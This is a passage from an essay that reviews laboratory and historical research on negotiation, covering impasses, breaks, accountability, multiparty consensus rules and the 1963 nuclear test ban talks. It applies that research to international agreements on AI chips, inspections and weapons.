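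Negotiators with plenty of time got stuck early more often than those in a hurry. Those who got stuck while negotiating over interests showed little integrative behavior at first but a great deal later, a switch that those negotiating over values did not make. Joint gain was also higher for interests than for values, especially without time pressure, and Harinck and De Dreu attribute this difference to the switch.

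McKersie and Walton had seen a similar sequence in labor talks. Each side begins by pressing its own demands and tries something else only when it realizes that pressure is making the conflict worse. On this view, an early impasse is useful because it shows both sides that neither can win by insisting.

The evidence that getting stuck leads to better deals is weaker than it looks, because Harinck and De Dreu varied the time and the subject but not which pairs got stuck. Four years later, they described their data on impasses as correlational. Pairs with high goals probably get stuck more often, and the dual concern model predicts that such pairs will reach better deals whether or not they get stuck. The impasse may therefore be a sign of firmness and have no benefit of its own.

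Access to chips is mostly a matter of interests, but for many governments, whether a machine may decide to kill a person is a matter of values. A state cannot easily trade part of one principle for part of another. If the laboratory pattern holds, a deadlock over autonomous weapons is less likely to lead to problem solving than a deadlock over supply chains. Many issues involve both interests and values. A state may oppose inspections because they would expose its trade secrets or because it sees them as an insult to its sovereignty, and it might be open to a trade only in the first case.

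Offers of compensation can make a conflict over values worse. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) describes research in which people on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict evaluated possible peace deals. Economic compensation backfired because people felt insulted by the idea that they would sell a sacred value. Symbolic concessions that meant something to the other side worked much better.

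Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, tested a related approach with 127 pairs. Without an intervention, pairs generally reached lower joint gains in a conflict over values than in one over resources. After negotiators affirmed the other side, pairs reached higher joint gains in the conflict over values. Negotiators can evidently make progress in such conflicts, but they may have to show respect before they look for trades.

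### Breaks and obstacles

Harinck and De Dreu (2008), in *Take a Break! Or not?*, ran two experiments and found that taking a break when talks go badly can backfire. They were testing a popular inference from the research on impasses, that negotiators should take such breaks. The negotiation adviser William Ury calls this going "to the balcony", where negotiators can look at the talks as a third party would.

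Seventy pairs of students had 15 minutes to negotiate six issues in the sale of a car, with room for trades between issues. After five minutes, the experimenter stopped some pairs for three minutes and told them to reflect on the negotiation. Other pairs spent the three minutes counting backward from 3,600 in steps of 13, which left them little chance to think about the car. A third group had no break. The pairs who reflected reached the worst deals and reported becoming more competitive after the break than the pairs who counted.

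In the second experiment, 38 pairs negotiated over the same car. During a five-minute break, some rearranged sentences containing competitive words such as "winning" and "dominant", and others did the same with cooperative words such as "helpful" and "constructive". The competitive words led to worse deals, while the cooperative words made no difference compared with having no break.

In *Getting stuck or stepping back* (2009), De Dreu, Giacomantonio and colleagues tested whether difficulties themselves make people step back and think. Pairs negotiated a labor contract with six issues. Four allowed trades, and on the other two one side's gain was exactly the other's loss. One of these two was worth far more than the other, so it was the obvious obstacle. The researchers put it in either the left or right column of the point table, since people who read from left to right notice the left column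 first. Pairs with the obstacle on the left rated it as more difficult and reached worse deals.

The table shows joint gain in these experiments. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over an even split the average pair achieved, where 0% is an even split and 100% is the best set of trades.

| Experiment | Condition | Joint points | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
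| Breaks, 70 pairs | Reflecting | 19,096 | 38% |
| | Counting backward | 20,033 | 54% |
| | No break | 19,873 | 51% |
| Breaks, 38 pairs | Competitive words | 18,783 | 33% |
| | Cooperative words | 19,900 | 52% |
| | No break | 19,885 | 51% |
| Obstacles, 47 pairs | Obstacle on the left | 1,445 | 43% |
| | Obstacle on the right | 1,516 | 64% |

In the first experiment, the difference between reflecting and having no break fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that reflection is worse than distraction is stronger than the evidence that it is worse than no break. The type of break did not affect how many agreements the pairs reached in either experiment on breaks.

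In another experiment with 57 pairs, De Dreu and colleagues asked participants beforehand to describe either their next Monday or a Monday two years away. The obstacle's position affected joint gain only among those who had written about the near future. Those who had written about the distant future apparently kept all the issues in view instead of fixating on the hard one. Putnam and colleagues review other research with similar results, in which people who took a distant view of a negotiation made more offers covering several issues and traded more on their low priorities.

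Negotiators often leave the hardest issue until last. De Dreu and colleagues cite the Oslo talks of the early 1990s, where Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization postponed Jerusalem and the settlements and began with easier matters. This may be riskier for diplomats than it was for the students in the laboratory, who had all six issues in front of them and 20 minutes to settle them. Diplomats who postpone an issue may not return to it for years, and if they have already signed away the easy issues by then, they have little left to trade for it.

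The situations here differ from those in the finding on temporary impasses, which may explain why the results look inconsistent. The experimenter called the breaks after five minutes, whether or not a pair was stuck, and an obstacle in the left-hand column is a nuisance rather than a deadlock. Harinck and De Dreu warn that their results may not apply to intense, high-stakes talks. They accept that an outing may have been pivotal in the 1978 Camp David negotiations, when President Carter took the Israeli and Egyptian leaders to the Gettysburg battlefield.

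A pause in AI talks can therefore help, depending on why the talks stopped and what the delegations do in the meantime. Schweinsberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of impasse. When they surveyed people about their most recent failed negotiation, 17% described an impasse that both sides wanted, 39% one that one side forced on the other, and 44% one that nobody wanted. A pause for further search is most promising when nobody wanted the impasse, because a government that prefers no agreement will probably still prefer that in six months.

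Delegations given no task during a pause are also likely to spend it working out how to win, as the reflecting students apparently did. A chair who adjourns a meeting could, for example, ask them to rank the open issues by importance or to draft two packages that their own government would find equally acceptable. No experiment on breaks has tested these tasks, but they would direct attention to trades, and drafting packages would also produce offers that the other side could learn from.

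### Negotiators who answer to someone else

Most of the people in these experiments bargained for themselves, whereas diplomats bargain for governments. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) found that time pressure made participants less competitive and more likely to reach agreement when they negotiated only for themselves, but more competitive and more likely to reach an impasse when they negotiated on behalf of constituents.

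This is a serious problem for any explanation of AI talks that relies on premature closure under deadlines. If delegates react as the accountable negotiators did, they will dig in as a deadline approaches, and a summit will fail for lack of concessions. Being watched may be enough to make them dig in. Putnam and colleagues report that negotiators used more threats and arguments when their constituents could see them, and that observation reduced cooperation even when the constituents did not hold them responsible for the settlement.

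The game that Mosterd and Rutte used may have magnified the effect. It had the payoffs of a *game of chicken*, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Standing firm until the last minute is a sensible gamble in such a game, but it might be less tempting in talks where negotiators can discover trades. The researchers also measured whether people agreed, not how good their agreements were, so accountable negotiators who do settle may still accept the first workable text.

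Accountability seems to cause trouble even without a deadline. *Accountability and Coalitions* (2017) studied students who were asked to form coalitions in groups of three, some of whom had to answer to another person. Groups of accountable negotiators performed worse overall and were less willing to include everyone in the deal. The reluctance to yield found earlier in accountable negotiators therefore protects them from a hasty compromise, but it can also prevent an agreement or limit it to those who are easiest to satisfy.

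### Did anyone measure the search?

The second premise is about how negotiators search, which is harder to observe than the points they score. A low joint gain could mean that two people stopped looking, looked in the wrong places, or saw the trade but one of them refused it. Researchers who infer a short search from a poor deal are therefore assuming what they are trying to prove.

Some of the experiments include better evidence. De Dreu tracked whether negotiators revised the fixed-pie assumption, which a successful search should change. Carnevale and Lawler measured how negotiators exchanged information, and Harinck and De Dreu compared integrative behavior early and late in the talks. But in the experiments on breaks and obstacles, the main result was joint gain, and the researchers relied on questionnaires to explain it. Pietrzak and colleagues filmed their pairs, but their finding about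 the search for solutions comes from what participants said afterward. Their two groups had equal scores, which is a good reason not to treat such reports as a record of what people did.

None of these researchers seems to have counted the alternatives that a pair considered after the first acceptable offer. That count would help distinguish premature closure from low goals. A rule that forbids early conceders to sign for ten minutes should improve their deals if they stop searching too soon, but if they merely aim low, they will wait and sign the same deal.

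## Negotiations with many parties and a consensus rule

Nearly all the negotiators in the experiments so far faced a single counterpart. AI talks usually involve many governments, often under a consensus rule. The third premise is that early concession spoils these talks as well. Objections from other states could limit the damage. But a larger group can also make trades that no two members could make alone, and these are easy to miss.

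### A trade that needs three states

Suppose a third state, C, joins A and B, and each now has one thing to give. A can supply chips, which only B wants. B can admit inspectors to its data centers, which only C wants. C can supply the minerals that chip factories need, which only A wants. A state that gives loses 20 points, and the state that receives gains 50.

| What the states do | A | B | C | Joint gain |
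|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplies chips to B | −20 | +50 | 0 | 30 |
| B admits C's inspectors | 0 | −20 | +50 | 30 |
| C supplies minerals to A | +50 | 0 | −20 | 30 |
| All three at once | +30 | +30 | +30 | 90 |

No pair can make a deal that benefits both its members. A can supply chips to B, but B has nothing that A wants in return, and the other two pairs have the same problem. If all three give at the same time, each gains 30 points.

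Touval's *Multilateral Negotiation* (1989) calls this "circular barter" and argues that opportunities for it grow with the number of parties. Money would make the circle unnecessary, since B could buy the chips for any price worth between 20 and 50 points. The circle is useful when a government cannot or will not accept cash for what it gives up.

People find circular trades more easily when all the parties talk together. In *Negotiation in Triads* (Palmer and Thompson, 1995), groups of three role-played an architectural firm designing a house. When all three members talked together, they were more likely to discover circular trades than two-way ones. When they could talk only in pairs, they were more likely to discover two-way trades, and they saw one another as more competitive. Diplomats do much of their bargaining in pairs, even at large conferences, so they may overlook circular trades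 even if no one has conceded too early.

Extra parties also make concessions harder to use. When only two parties negotiate, a concession by one encourages the other to reciprocate. In larger talks, as Touval points out, a concession to one state may harm another, and negotiators sometimes do not notice that they have received one. A state may therefore concede something to show goodwill and get nothing back because no one kept track of the concession.

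Researchers disagree about whether all this makes groups worse at negotiating. In an experiment with 182 participants, Traavik (2011), in *Is bigger better?*, found that pairs scored more points than groups of four and felt better about the result. The groups shared more information about priorities but also had a stronger fixed-pie bias. In the three studies Laurie Weingart and her co-authors report in *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations*, people facing several counterparts assumed less often than pairs did that everyone's interests were opposed. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Weingart works, they also reached effective agreements just as well as pairs did. The difference could be partly due to timing, because Weingart's team studied the assumptions people bring to a negotiation, whereas Traavik's participants may have filled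 in their questionnaire after a frustrating one.

### Unanimity and majority rule in the laboratory

A group of three also needs a decision rule. *Group negotiation* (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988) compared small groups that decided unanimously with those that decided by majority. The unanimous groups were more likely to integrate their interests and achieve higher total outcomes. Majority groups that followed an explicit agenda divided resources more unequally, and their members more often formed coalitions against the remaining members.

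The likely reason is that under majority rule, two members of a group of three can settle between themselves and leave the third with little. Under unanimity, they have to keep searching until they find something the third will accept. This counts against simply extending the two-party argument to larger groups.

Thompson and colleagues also predicted that groups without high aspirations would earn less, but found no support for this. One failed prediction is weak evidence that goals do not matter in groups, but perhaps a veto has some of the effect in groups that high goals have between two people.

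The agenda also matters, although the 1988 experiment did not find that explicit agendas reduced profit as the researchers had expected. Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, found that groups that took issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that negotiated packages. Groups that combined the issue-by-issue agenda with majority rule did significantly worse than all the others.

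Unanimity looks much less helpful when two members want similar things and the third does not. In *Integrative and distributive negotiation in small groups* (2002), Beersma and De Dreu varied whether groups had this split, whether they decided by majority or unanimously, and whether their members cared about the group or only themselves. Groups with the split bargained more competitively and reached lower joint outcomes, especially when their members were selfish and had to agree unanimously.

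*Majority and minority influence in group negotiation* (Ten Velden, Beersma and De Dreu, 2007) reports a later experiment with 97 groups of three, which examined the motives of the majority and the minority separately. Under unanimity, minority members blocked decisions and harmed the group only if they were self-interested. Under majority rule, the majority ganged up on the minority only if the majority was self-interested.

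Governments are mostly self-interested in this sense. When many of them want a rule and a few do not, consensus talks resemble the groups that needed unanimity and had a selfish minority. Obstruction was the problem in those groups, and their talks could go badly even if nobody conceded early.

### When goodwill helps a group

Prosocial pairs reach better deals only if they resist yielding, but the results for groups are less clear. In *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups*, Beersma and De Dreu (1999) had groups of three students negotiate a joint venture, rewarding some groups as a team and the members of others individually. The groups rewarded as a team reached more integrative agreements, had fewer impasses, and reported more trust and problem solving.

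Schei, Rognes and De Dreu (2008), in *Are Individualistic Orientations Collectively Valuable in Group Negotiations?*, found nearly the reverse. They gave 228 business students, in groups of three, 45 minutes to plan a shared office complex for an airline, an insurer and a consulting firm. Three of the five issues allowed logrolling. Each student had written orders from their company's management to maximize either the company's own outcome or both its own and the group's. Each also knew the other two students' orders.

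The table gives results for the 60 groups in which all three members correctly recalled their orders. Joint points could range from 675 to 825. The groups rated their own problem solving, such as honest exchange of information, from 1 to 5.

| Members of the group | Joint points | Problem solving in the first quarter of the talks | Problem solving in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperative | 750 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
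| Two cooperative, one individualistic | 740 | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| One cooperative, two individualistic | 749 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Three individualistic | 802 | 3.55 | 4.52 |

The wholly individualistic groups began with the least problem solving and ended with the most. They also argued and pressed one another less toward the end. Schei and colleagues suggest these students realized that nobody would give way, so each could do well only by finding trades. The researchers think the cooperative groups took the first acceptable solution. The cooperative groups were also the most satisfied, at 3.74 on a five-point scale compared with 3.36 for the individualists.

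That is close to premature closure in a group. But only 12 of the 60 groups were wholly individualistic, and the description of their behavior comes from a questionnaire that members discussed afterward. The change in behavior also did not statistically explain their higher scores. That the cooperative groups stopped searching is therefore still a guess.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict between these findings. Schei and colleagues point out that in a 1993 experiment by Weingart and others, cooperative groups beat individualistic ones only when they took issues one at a time. In Beersma and De Dreu's 2002 experiment, cooperative groups did better only when there was a natural majority. Selfish groups can easily get stuck in both situations, and goodwill helps people overcome the obstacles. Groups that settle issues separately can't trade one against another,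 and a natural majority has little reason to trade with the member outside it.

| Situation | Which groups reached higher joint gains |
|---|---|
| Issues taken one at a time | Cooperative |
| Issues considered together | No clear difference |
| Two members with compatible interests against a third | Cooperative |
| No natural majority | No clear difference |
| No natural majority, and members know that all are self-interested | Individualistic |

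The last row depends only on the 2008 study by Schei and colleagues. Two of them had used the same office task in 2005 and found no difference between cooperative, individualistic and mixed groups. The main change in 2008 was that participants knew one another's orders. That may be why the individualists did so well, though with 12 groups the result could also be luck.

The 1999 result is harder to apply to governments, which have nothing quite like team rewards. Those rewards give each member a direct stake in the total, which is a stronger reason to cooperate than an order to consider the group. Diplomats resemble Schei's individualists in that they follow instructions from home and assume the others do too. They differ if their talks have a natural majority or proceed article by article, and the experiments suggest that self-interest does harm in those settings.

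### Partial deals that cannot be undone

In most laboratory tasks, parties can withdraw their offers until they all accept a complete deal, although an early offer may end the search for a better one. Real talks often produce smaller agreements along the way, and these can rule out trades the parties could have made later.

Suppose B admits C's inspectors on the first morning as a gesture of goodwill, and cannot reverse the decision. B loses 20 points and C gains 50. C now has everything it wanted, so it has no reason to supply minerals to A. Without the minerals, A will not supply chips to B. The joint gain is 30 instead of 90, and only B is worse off than before.

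*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents computer games in which, each turn, two of the players may agree on a few new commitments that nobody can later withdraw. The players receive points only at the end, according to which goals the accumulated commitments have achieved.

Some of the games contain what the researchers call a poison pill. For example, a joint project might be worth 30 points to each of two players. One player offers the project together with an extra commitment that adds 10 points to its own score and subtracts 25 from its partner's. The partner gains 5 points by accepting, but it could gain 30 by refusing and agreeing to the project without the commitment in a later turn. Accepting also lowers the pair's total from 60 to 45.

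Benac and colleagues compared three rules for judging offers. An *immediate* player accepts any offer that doesn't immediately leave it worse off. A *cautious* player assumes that the outcomes it wants will happen anyway, so it considers only the harm an offer might do. An *eager* player assumes that others will bring about some of the outcomes it dislikes, so it tolerates losses to secure gains early. The table shows the total gain over players who acted alone, in games where interests often conflicted.

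| Game | Immediate | Cautious | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad goals balanced | 14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mostly bad goals | 5.7 | 12.4 | −185.8 |
| Mostly bad goals, with poison pills | −12.8 | 11.6 | −196.6 |
| Mostly good goals | 46.9 | −260.5 | 53.7 |
| Climate role-play | 18.9 | −82.7 | 26.6 |

Where most goals were bad for most players, those who committed eagerly ended up far worse off than if they had never negotiated. Players who took any immediate gain also ended up worse off in games with poison pills, though by less. Cautious players did badly where most goals were good, and also in the climate games, which had 22 players and 45 goals that a language model extracted from position papers people wrote for a role-play of climate talks. Some of the averages are very uncertain, especially the two large losses for cautious players, and the gap between eager and immediate players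 in the climate games could easily be due to chance.

Early commitment hurts players in these games for a different reason than in two-party experiments, where hurried negotiators failed to learn what the other side wanted. In these games, every player knows everyone's preferences from the start, but a player who commits too early loses options. A diplomat could therefore know exactly what the other states want and still concede too soon.

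The players are computer programs, so we cannot infer from the results how often people make this mistake. The games are also closer to separate contracts between two governments than to conferences. Within a conference, Touval writes, states often reach tentative and conditional understandings, which they can reopen before the final text. But if A signs a ten-year chip contract with B in the spring, it cannot offer those chips in exchange for inspection rights in the autumn.

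### Diplomatic consensus and the least ambitious program

The unanimity rule that worked well in the laboratory is stricter than diplomatic consensus. Each group in the office experiment had to settle all five issues to reach an agreement, whereas diplomats reach consensus as long as no one objects.

Touval writes that the chair can reach consensus by narrowing a text to the issues on which everyone agrees, choosing ambiguous wording, or letting states record reservations. He uses the political scientist Robert Rothstein's term "counterfeit agreements" for the results of ambiguity, but thinks an imprecise agreement is often better than none.

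These techniques weaken the reason unanimity helps. In laboratory experiments, a group has to win over a reluctant member, usually by giving it something, whereas diplomats can delete the clause it objects to. Suppose C dislikes its duty to supply minerals, and the chair removes that clause. A then objects to supplying chips, since it would get nothing in return. Once that clause is gone, B objects to the inspections, and the chair deletes those too. Each deletion resolves a real objection, but the final text contains no commitments.

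The political scientist Arild Underdal described a similar result in 1980 as the *law of the least ambitious program*. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law applies where all significant parties must agree to a measure and consider it "only on its own merits". Collective action then goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Underdal also assumed that states act rationally and care only about their own gains.

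In symbols, let *s*ᵢ be the largest share of its data centers that state *i* would open to inspectors under a common rule. The law predicts a rule no stricter than

min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ).

If state A would accept a rule with 80% coverage, state B 50% and state C 20%, a rule adopted by consensus will cover at most 20%. Adding a fourth state can lower but not raise this limit.

The condition about merits matters most for this argument. If A offers C a supply of chips in return for accepting 50%, C is no longer judging inspections on their merits, and the limit moves. Underdal accepted that arguments, side payments and pressure can sometimes shift a reluctant state. Logrolling and circular trades can also do this.

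The law also provides a rival explanation for shallow agreements. In the example, nobody conceded early or stopped searching. Even if A had held out for 80% for years, the rule would still cover only 20%. A weak text that passed by consensus is therefore poor evidence of premature closure. It is better evidence if the states had something else to trade and never discussed it.

In 1998 Underdal added that only *pivotal* states, those whose participation the agreement needs, have a real veto. If any other state refuses to join, the rest can go ahead without it. Hovi and Sprinz mention the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took effect even though the United States had rejected it. They also cite a database of environmental agreements in which states used unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases, though the formal rules required it in only 47%.

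Hovi and Sprinz also show that unanimity can protect an ambitious rule once states have adopted it. If the rule stays in force until they all agree to change it, any state that supports it can veto its repeal. The order of proposals can also matter. Suppose A prefers a strict text and B a loose one, but both would rather have either text than none. If the chair puts the strict text forward first, B can safely block it, because A will then accept the loose one. If the loose text comes first, A can block it and get the strict one. A state that accepts the first tolerable text gives up this advantage, although its early concession may change only how the gains are divided and not their total.

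One response to Underdal's law is to invite fewer states. *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (Victor, 2006) argues for limiting key climate agreements to the countries that matter most. For AI, the equivalent would be talks among the few states that make advanced chips or train the most capable models. But a smaller group may have fewer possible trades. In the circle of A, B and C, excluding any one state leaves the other two with nothing to exchange.

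### From three negotiators to 128 states

Three parties form only three pairs, but the weapons convention's 128 parties form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 possible groups of three, so no delegation could examine even a small share of the possible trades. Under a consensus rule, the number of vetoes is also a problem. If each of the other 127 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%, compared with 98% if there were only two other states.

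Experiments with votes on how to divide a sum support the same conclusion. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* found that first proposals failed more often in larger groups and under unanimity, which led to costly delay. More people had to agree, many rejected anything less than an equal share, and proposers in large groups demanded more for themselves. A first draft is therefore less likely to end the search in a large consensus forum than between two people. However, the participants were only dividing a sum, so they had no trades to discover during the delay.

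Large talks are more manageable than these numbers imply because states do not decide independently. Touval describes how more than 150 states at the UN conference on the law of the sea formed a much smaller number of groups, some of them overlapping. Many less interested states also go along with what the active ones arrange. Talks among 128 parties may therefore work more like a negotiation among a handful of blocs, which is closer to what researchers have studied.

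The members of a bloc have to agree on a common position, often before they know what the other blocs would trade. Touval notes that changing this position later requires a difficult renegotiation inside the bloc, so members prefer to leave it alone. They may well have settled on it because it was the first one they could all accept. In large talks, premature closure could therefore happen within each bloc before the main negotiation begins, and the other blocs would see only a refusal to move.

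## Governments as negotiators: evidence from diplomacy and earlier treaties

The fourth premise is that governments concede in the same sense as laboratory negotiators. However, a bloc that has fixed its position in advance leaves its delegates little to concede, and a single government often does the same. Studies of diplomats partly support the premise. Three treaties, on nuclear tests, biological weapons and the ozone layer, provide a rougher test. Only the biological weapons treaty looks much like the laboratory pattern, and even there, the better deal that negotiators supposedly missed may never have been available.

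### How a government concedes

A student in a bargaining experiment can lower a demand without consulting anyone and loses only points, but a government's delegate needs agreement at home first. Suppose country A's delegate wants to ask for access to half of country B's data centers instead of all of them. A's intelligence agencies want full access, and its trade ministry fears that B will ask for the same right in return. The delegate can't propose the change until they agree. A concession that A offers on the first morning of talks may therefore follow months of argument within its government.

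The concession must then win approval at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described national leaders as playing a *two-level game*. They bargain both with foreign governments and with the people at home whose approval an agreement needs, whether or not there is a formal vote. He called the set of agreements that would win this approval a government's *win-set*. Two governments can ratify only a deal that lies in both win-sets.

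Suppose A's government would accept 40 points but its legislature insists on 55. The legislature would reject the even split, worth 50 to A, but approve the trade of inspections for chips, worth 80. Here ratification protects A from its government's hasty compromise. But legislators may not add up the points as the government does. If a committee that cares only about chips can block the treaty, it will reject the trade, because A gives B everything on chips, but it might well accept the even split. Logrolling requires each side to lose on some issue, and the people who care most about that issue may have a veto.

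Putnam opens with a more encouraging example, the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. In each country some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were requesting, and the agreement helped them win the argument at home.

Governments also bargain in front of an audience. A compromise that looks acceptable when two delegations reach it privately can look like surrender when one of them offers it publicly. A government may also concede something mainly to impress neutral states, or to see whether a rival will respond. An early concession by a state can therefore be a gesture, a final position or a real loss, and the other side has to guess which it is.

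### What researchers have found about diplomats

*Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) combined the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments to find out what makes people stick to their opening positions. The table gives some of the average effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What made negotiators yield less | Average effect |
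|---|---|
| Preparing a strategy instead of studying the issues | 0.39 |
| Seeing the negotiation as a competition | 0.39 |
| Negotiating in front of teammates or other onlookers | 0.28 |
| Representing a group instead of oneself | 0.24 |
| Negotiating over large issues instead of small ones | 0.13 |

Representing other people had a smaller effect than most of the factors Druckman examined, which gives some support for applying student experiments to diplomats. But it seemed to matter more when the negotiator answered to a superior, when teammates were in the room, and when there was no obvious solution that she could defend at home. Diplomats typically work under these conditions. They also tend to prepare by drafting positions with their own colleagues, which had one of the two strongest effects.

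Such pressures have a larger effect when combined. Druckman compared these results with a simulated conference on industrial emissions, which he ran once with scientists and once with experienced diplomats. Some delegates worked under several conditions that favored compromise, and others under several that discouraged it. The difference in yielding corresponded to a correlation of 0.59, compared with an average of 0.31 in the experiments that varied one condition at a time.

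Druckman measured how far people moved from their positions and how quickly they agreed, but these measures don't show whether the deals were good. Still, diplomats responded to the same kinds of pressure as other people. Most of the pressures in their work discourage concession, so early concession is probably less common among governments than among students.

*Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes* (Wagner and Druckman, 2010) used diplomatic records to study the quality of deals in eleven negotiations that the United States conducted between 1938 and 1955, including trade talks with Turkey and the treaty that restored Austria's independence. Wagner had already classified the negotiators' statements as problem solving or bargaining, and the articles of each agreement as integrative, compromises or one-sided. Problem solving tended to go with integrative articles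 and with fair procedure, meaning that the talks were open, the parties were fairly represented and treated, and they agreed voluntarily. Fair procedure partly accounted for the link between problem solving and how long the agreements lasted.

In *Negotiations in the UN Commission on Sustainable Development*, Wagner (1999) found a similar link between problem solving and integrative outcomes among coalitions of states at four UN sessions. In *Explaining negotiation outcomes*, Irmer and Druckman (2009) found such a link across 26 settlements of violent conflicts, even after controlling for the circumstances of each. They suggest that growing trust explains it.

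These results support the idea that exploration improves international agreements. But the eleven American cases and the 26 settlements all ended in agreement, so they cannot show why other talks fail. Governments with compatible interests may also find it easier to solve problems together, in which case those interests would account for both the good discussion and the good deal. The record of the eleven cases is also one-sided, because American officials wrote it. A second coder agreed with the first on 73% of the statements.

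Diplomats have room to improve. Hopmann concludes in *Two Paradigms of Negotiation* that they bargain more often than they solve problems. In *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, Odell (2010) describes a simulation in which government trade officials under time pressure relied on fixed rules of thumb and often failed to respond to new information in others' moves. They also showed self-serving bias, as students do. Many political scientists doubt that such habits matter once ministries and voters constrain a delegate. Odell replies that governments often give delegations considerable freedom, and that a whole agency can share a bias.

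The timing may be different for governments, though. The students in Harinck and De Dreu's study began by competing and turned to problem solving after they got stuck. Studies of the European Union that Odell reviews found more integrative behavior early than late. In one case, officials debated with open minds only in a subcommittee and only in the early phase, and ordinary bargaining took over at higher levels. If that is typical, governments have their best chance to find trades before ministers join the talks.

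Odell's own work on the World Trade Organization (WTO) suggests a different reason for deadlock. He proposes that negotiators move toward problem solving when their alternative to an agreement gets worse, and away from it when the alternative improves. Fraga (2016) applied three of his hypotheses to WTO conferences in Cancún and Hong Kong, and confirmed this one and another that links negotiators' strategies to the breaking of deadlocks. If Odell is right, governments search poorly for trades because they are comfortable without a deal, and teaching delegates to search better would have little effect until that changed.

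Field studies of negotiation are rare. *Research methods in negotiation* (Buelens, Van De Woestyne and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 941 articles published between 1965 and 2004 and found that about 2% were field studies. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from individual treaties.

### The test ban: a number before a definition

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The hardest problem was underground testing, because an explosion can resemble a small earthquake on distant instruments. The Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union suspected them of wanting to spy. For years the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow.

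| Date | Soviet position on inspections | Western position on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 a year | 20 a year |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 a year | 7 a year |
| April 1963 | 2 or 3 a year, with hints of withdrawing the offer | Reportedly 30 over seven years |
| July 1963 | None | None, in a ban that permits underground tests |

The first two rows come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and the April figures come from *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news report in Papers Past. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev revived it in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association.

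While the proposed number of inspections changed, nobody had settled what an inspection would involve. In February 1963 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the United States had no clear position on many of the details. He listed the size of the area inspectors could search, the size and nationality of their team, the evidence they would need to choose a site, and whether the host could close off sensitive installations.

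Without those details, the number of inspections meant little. Three inspections of 500 square kilometers each would cover 1,500 square kilometers, more than the 1,400 covered by seven inspections of 200 each. The details might also have allowed a trade, because the two sides worried about different things. Moscow could perhaps have accepted more visits in return for neutral inspectors and larger closed areas, which would have addressed its fear of spying.

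The order of business discouraged them from looking. In January 1963 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said his government would discuss the specifications of automatic earthquake-monitoring stations only after agreement on their locations and on a quota of three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. At the disarmament conference in Geneva, an Eastern-bloc delegate called discussion of the technical details "fruitless" while the quota was unsettled, according to the United Nations record. The Western governments replied that they could not settle the number without knowing how inspections would work. Some outsiders agreed with Moscow about the order. The Harvard Crimson editorial *Towards a Test Ban* urged the negotiators to pick a compromise number and then move on to matters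 such as the inspection team.

The Soviet concession of 1962 was early, since neither side yet knew what the other needed from an inspection. The Americans treated it as an opening bid, whereas the laboratory pattern would predict that they would accept it and stop looking. Tsarapkin insisted that it was a basis for agreement and not for bargaining, since his government objected in principle to even one inspection. A Soviet official named Zhukov later said that the leadership had understood from Wiesner that two or three inspections would be enough, and felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records this account, which reached Washington through an American magazine editor. Experiments that use a point table cannot produce this kind of failure, because an offer is worth the same number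 of points whoever makes it.

On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* recounts that the American and British envoys then agreed to pursue a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections. The negotiators initialed it ten days later. Britain and the United States had already proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959, according to the IAEA. The parties took it up only after four years of failing to get more, rather than settling for the first tolerable idea.

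Officials at home may have closed the search too soon, if anyone did. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, write that Americans modeled the control of nuclear weapons on universal bodies such as the UN, without much thought about what the controls had to do. Yet a wider search might still have failed. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, came to believe that Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China, and a three-environment ban served that purpose. Kennedy also had to win over the Senate and his own military chiefs, who would support the treaty only with a vigorous program of underground tests. *The ratification premium* describes such deals with other elites as a way for dovish presidents to escape domestic constraints.

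The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before it, nearly all of them underground. A 1991 attempt to amend it into a complete ban failed because each of the three original parties had a veto. States adopted a separate comprehensive treaty in 1996, with provisions for on-site inspection, but it has never entered into force.

### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

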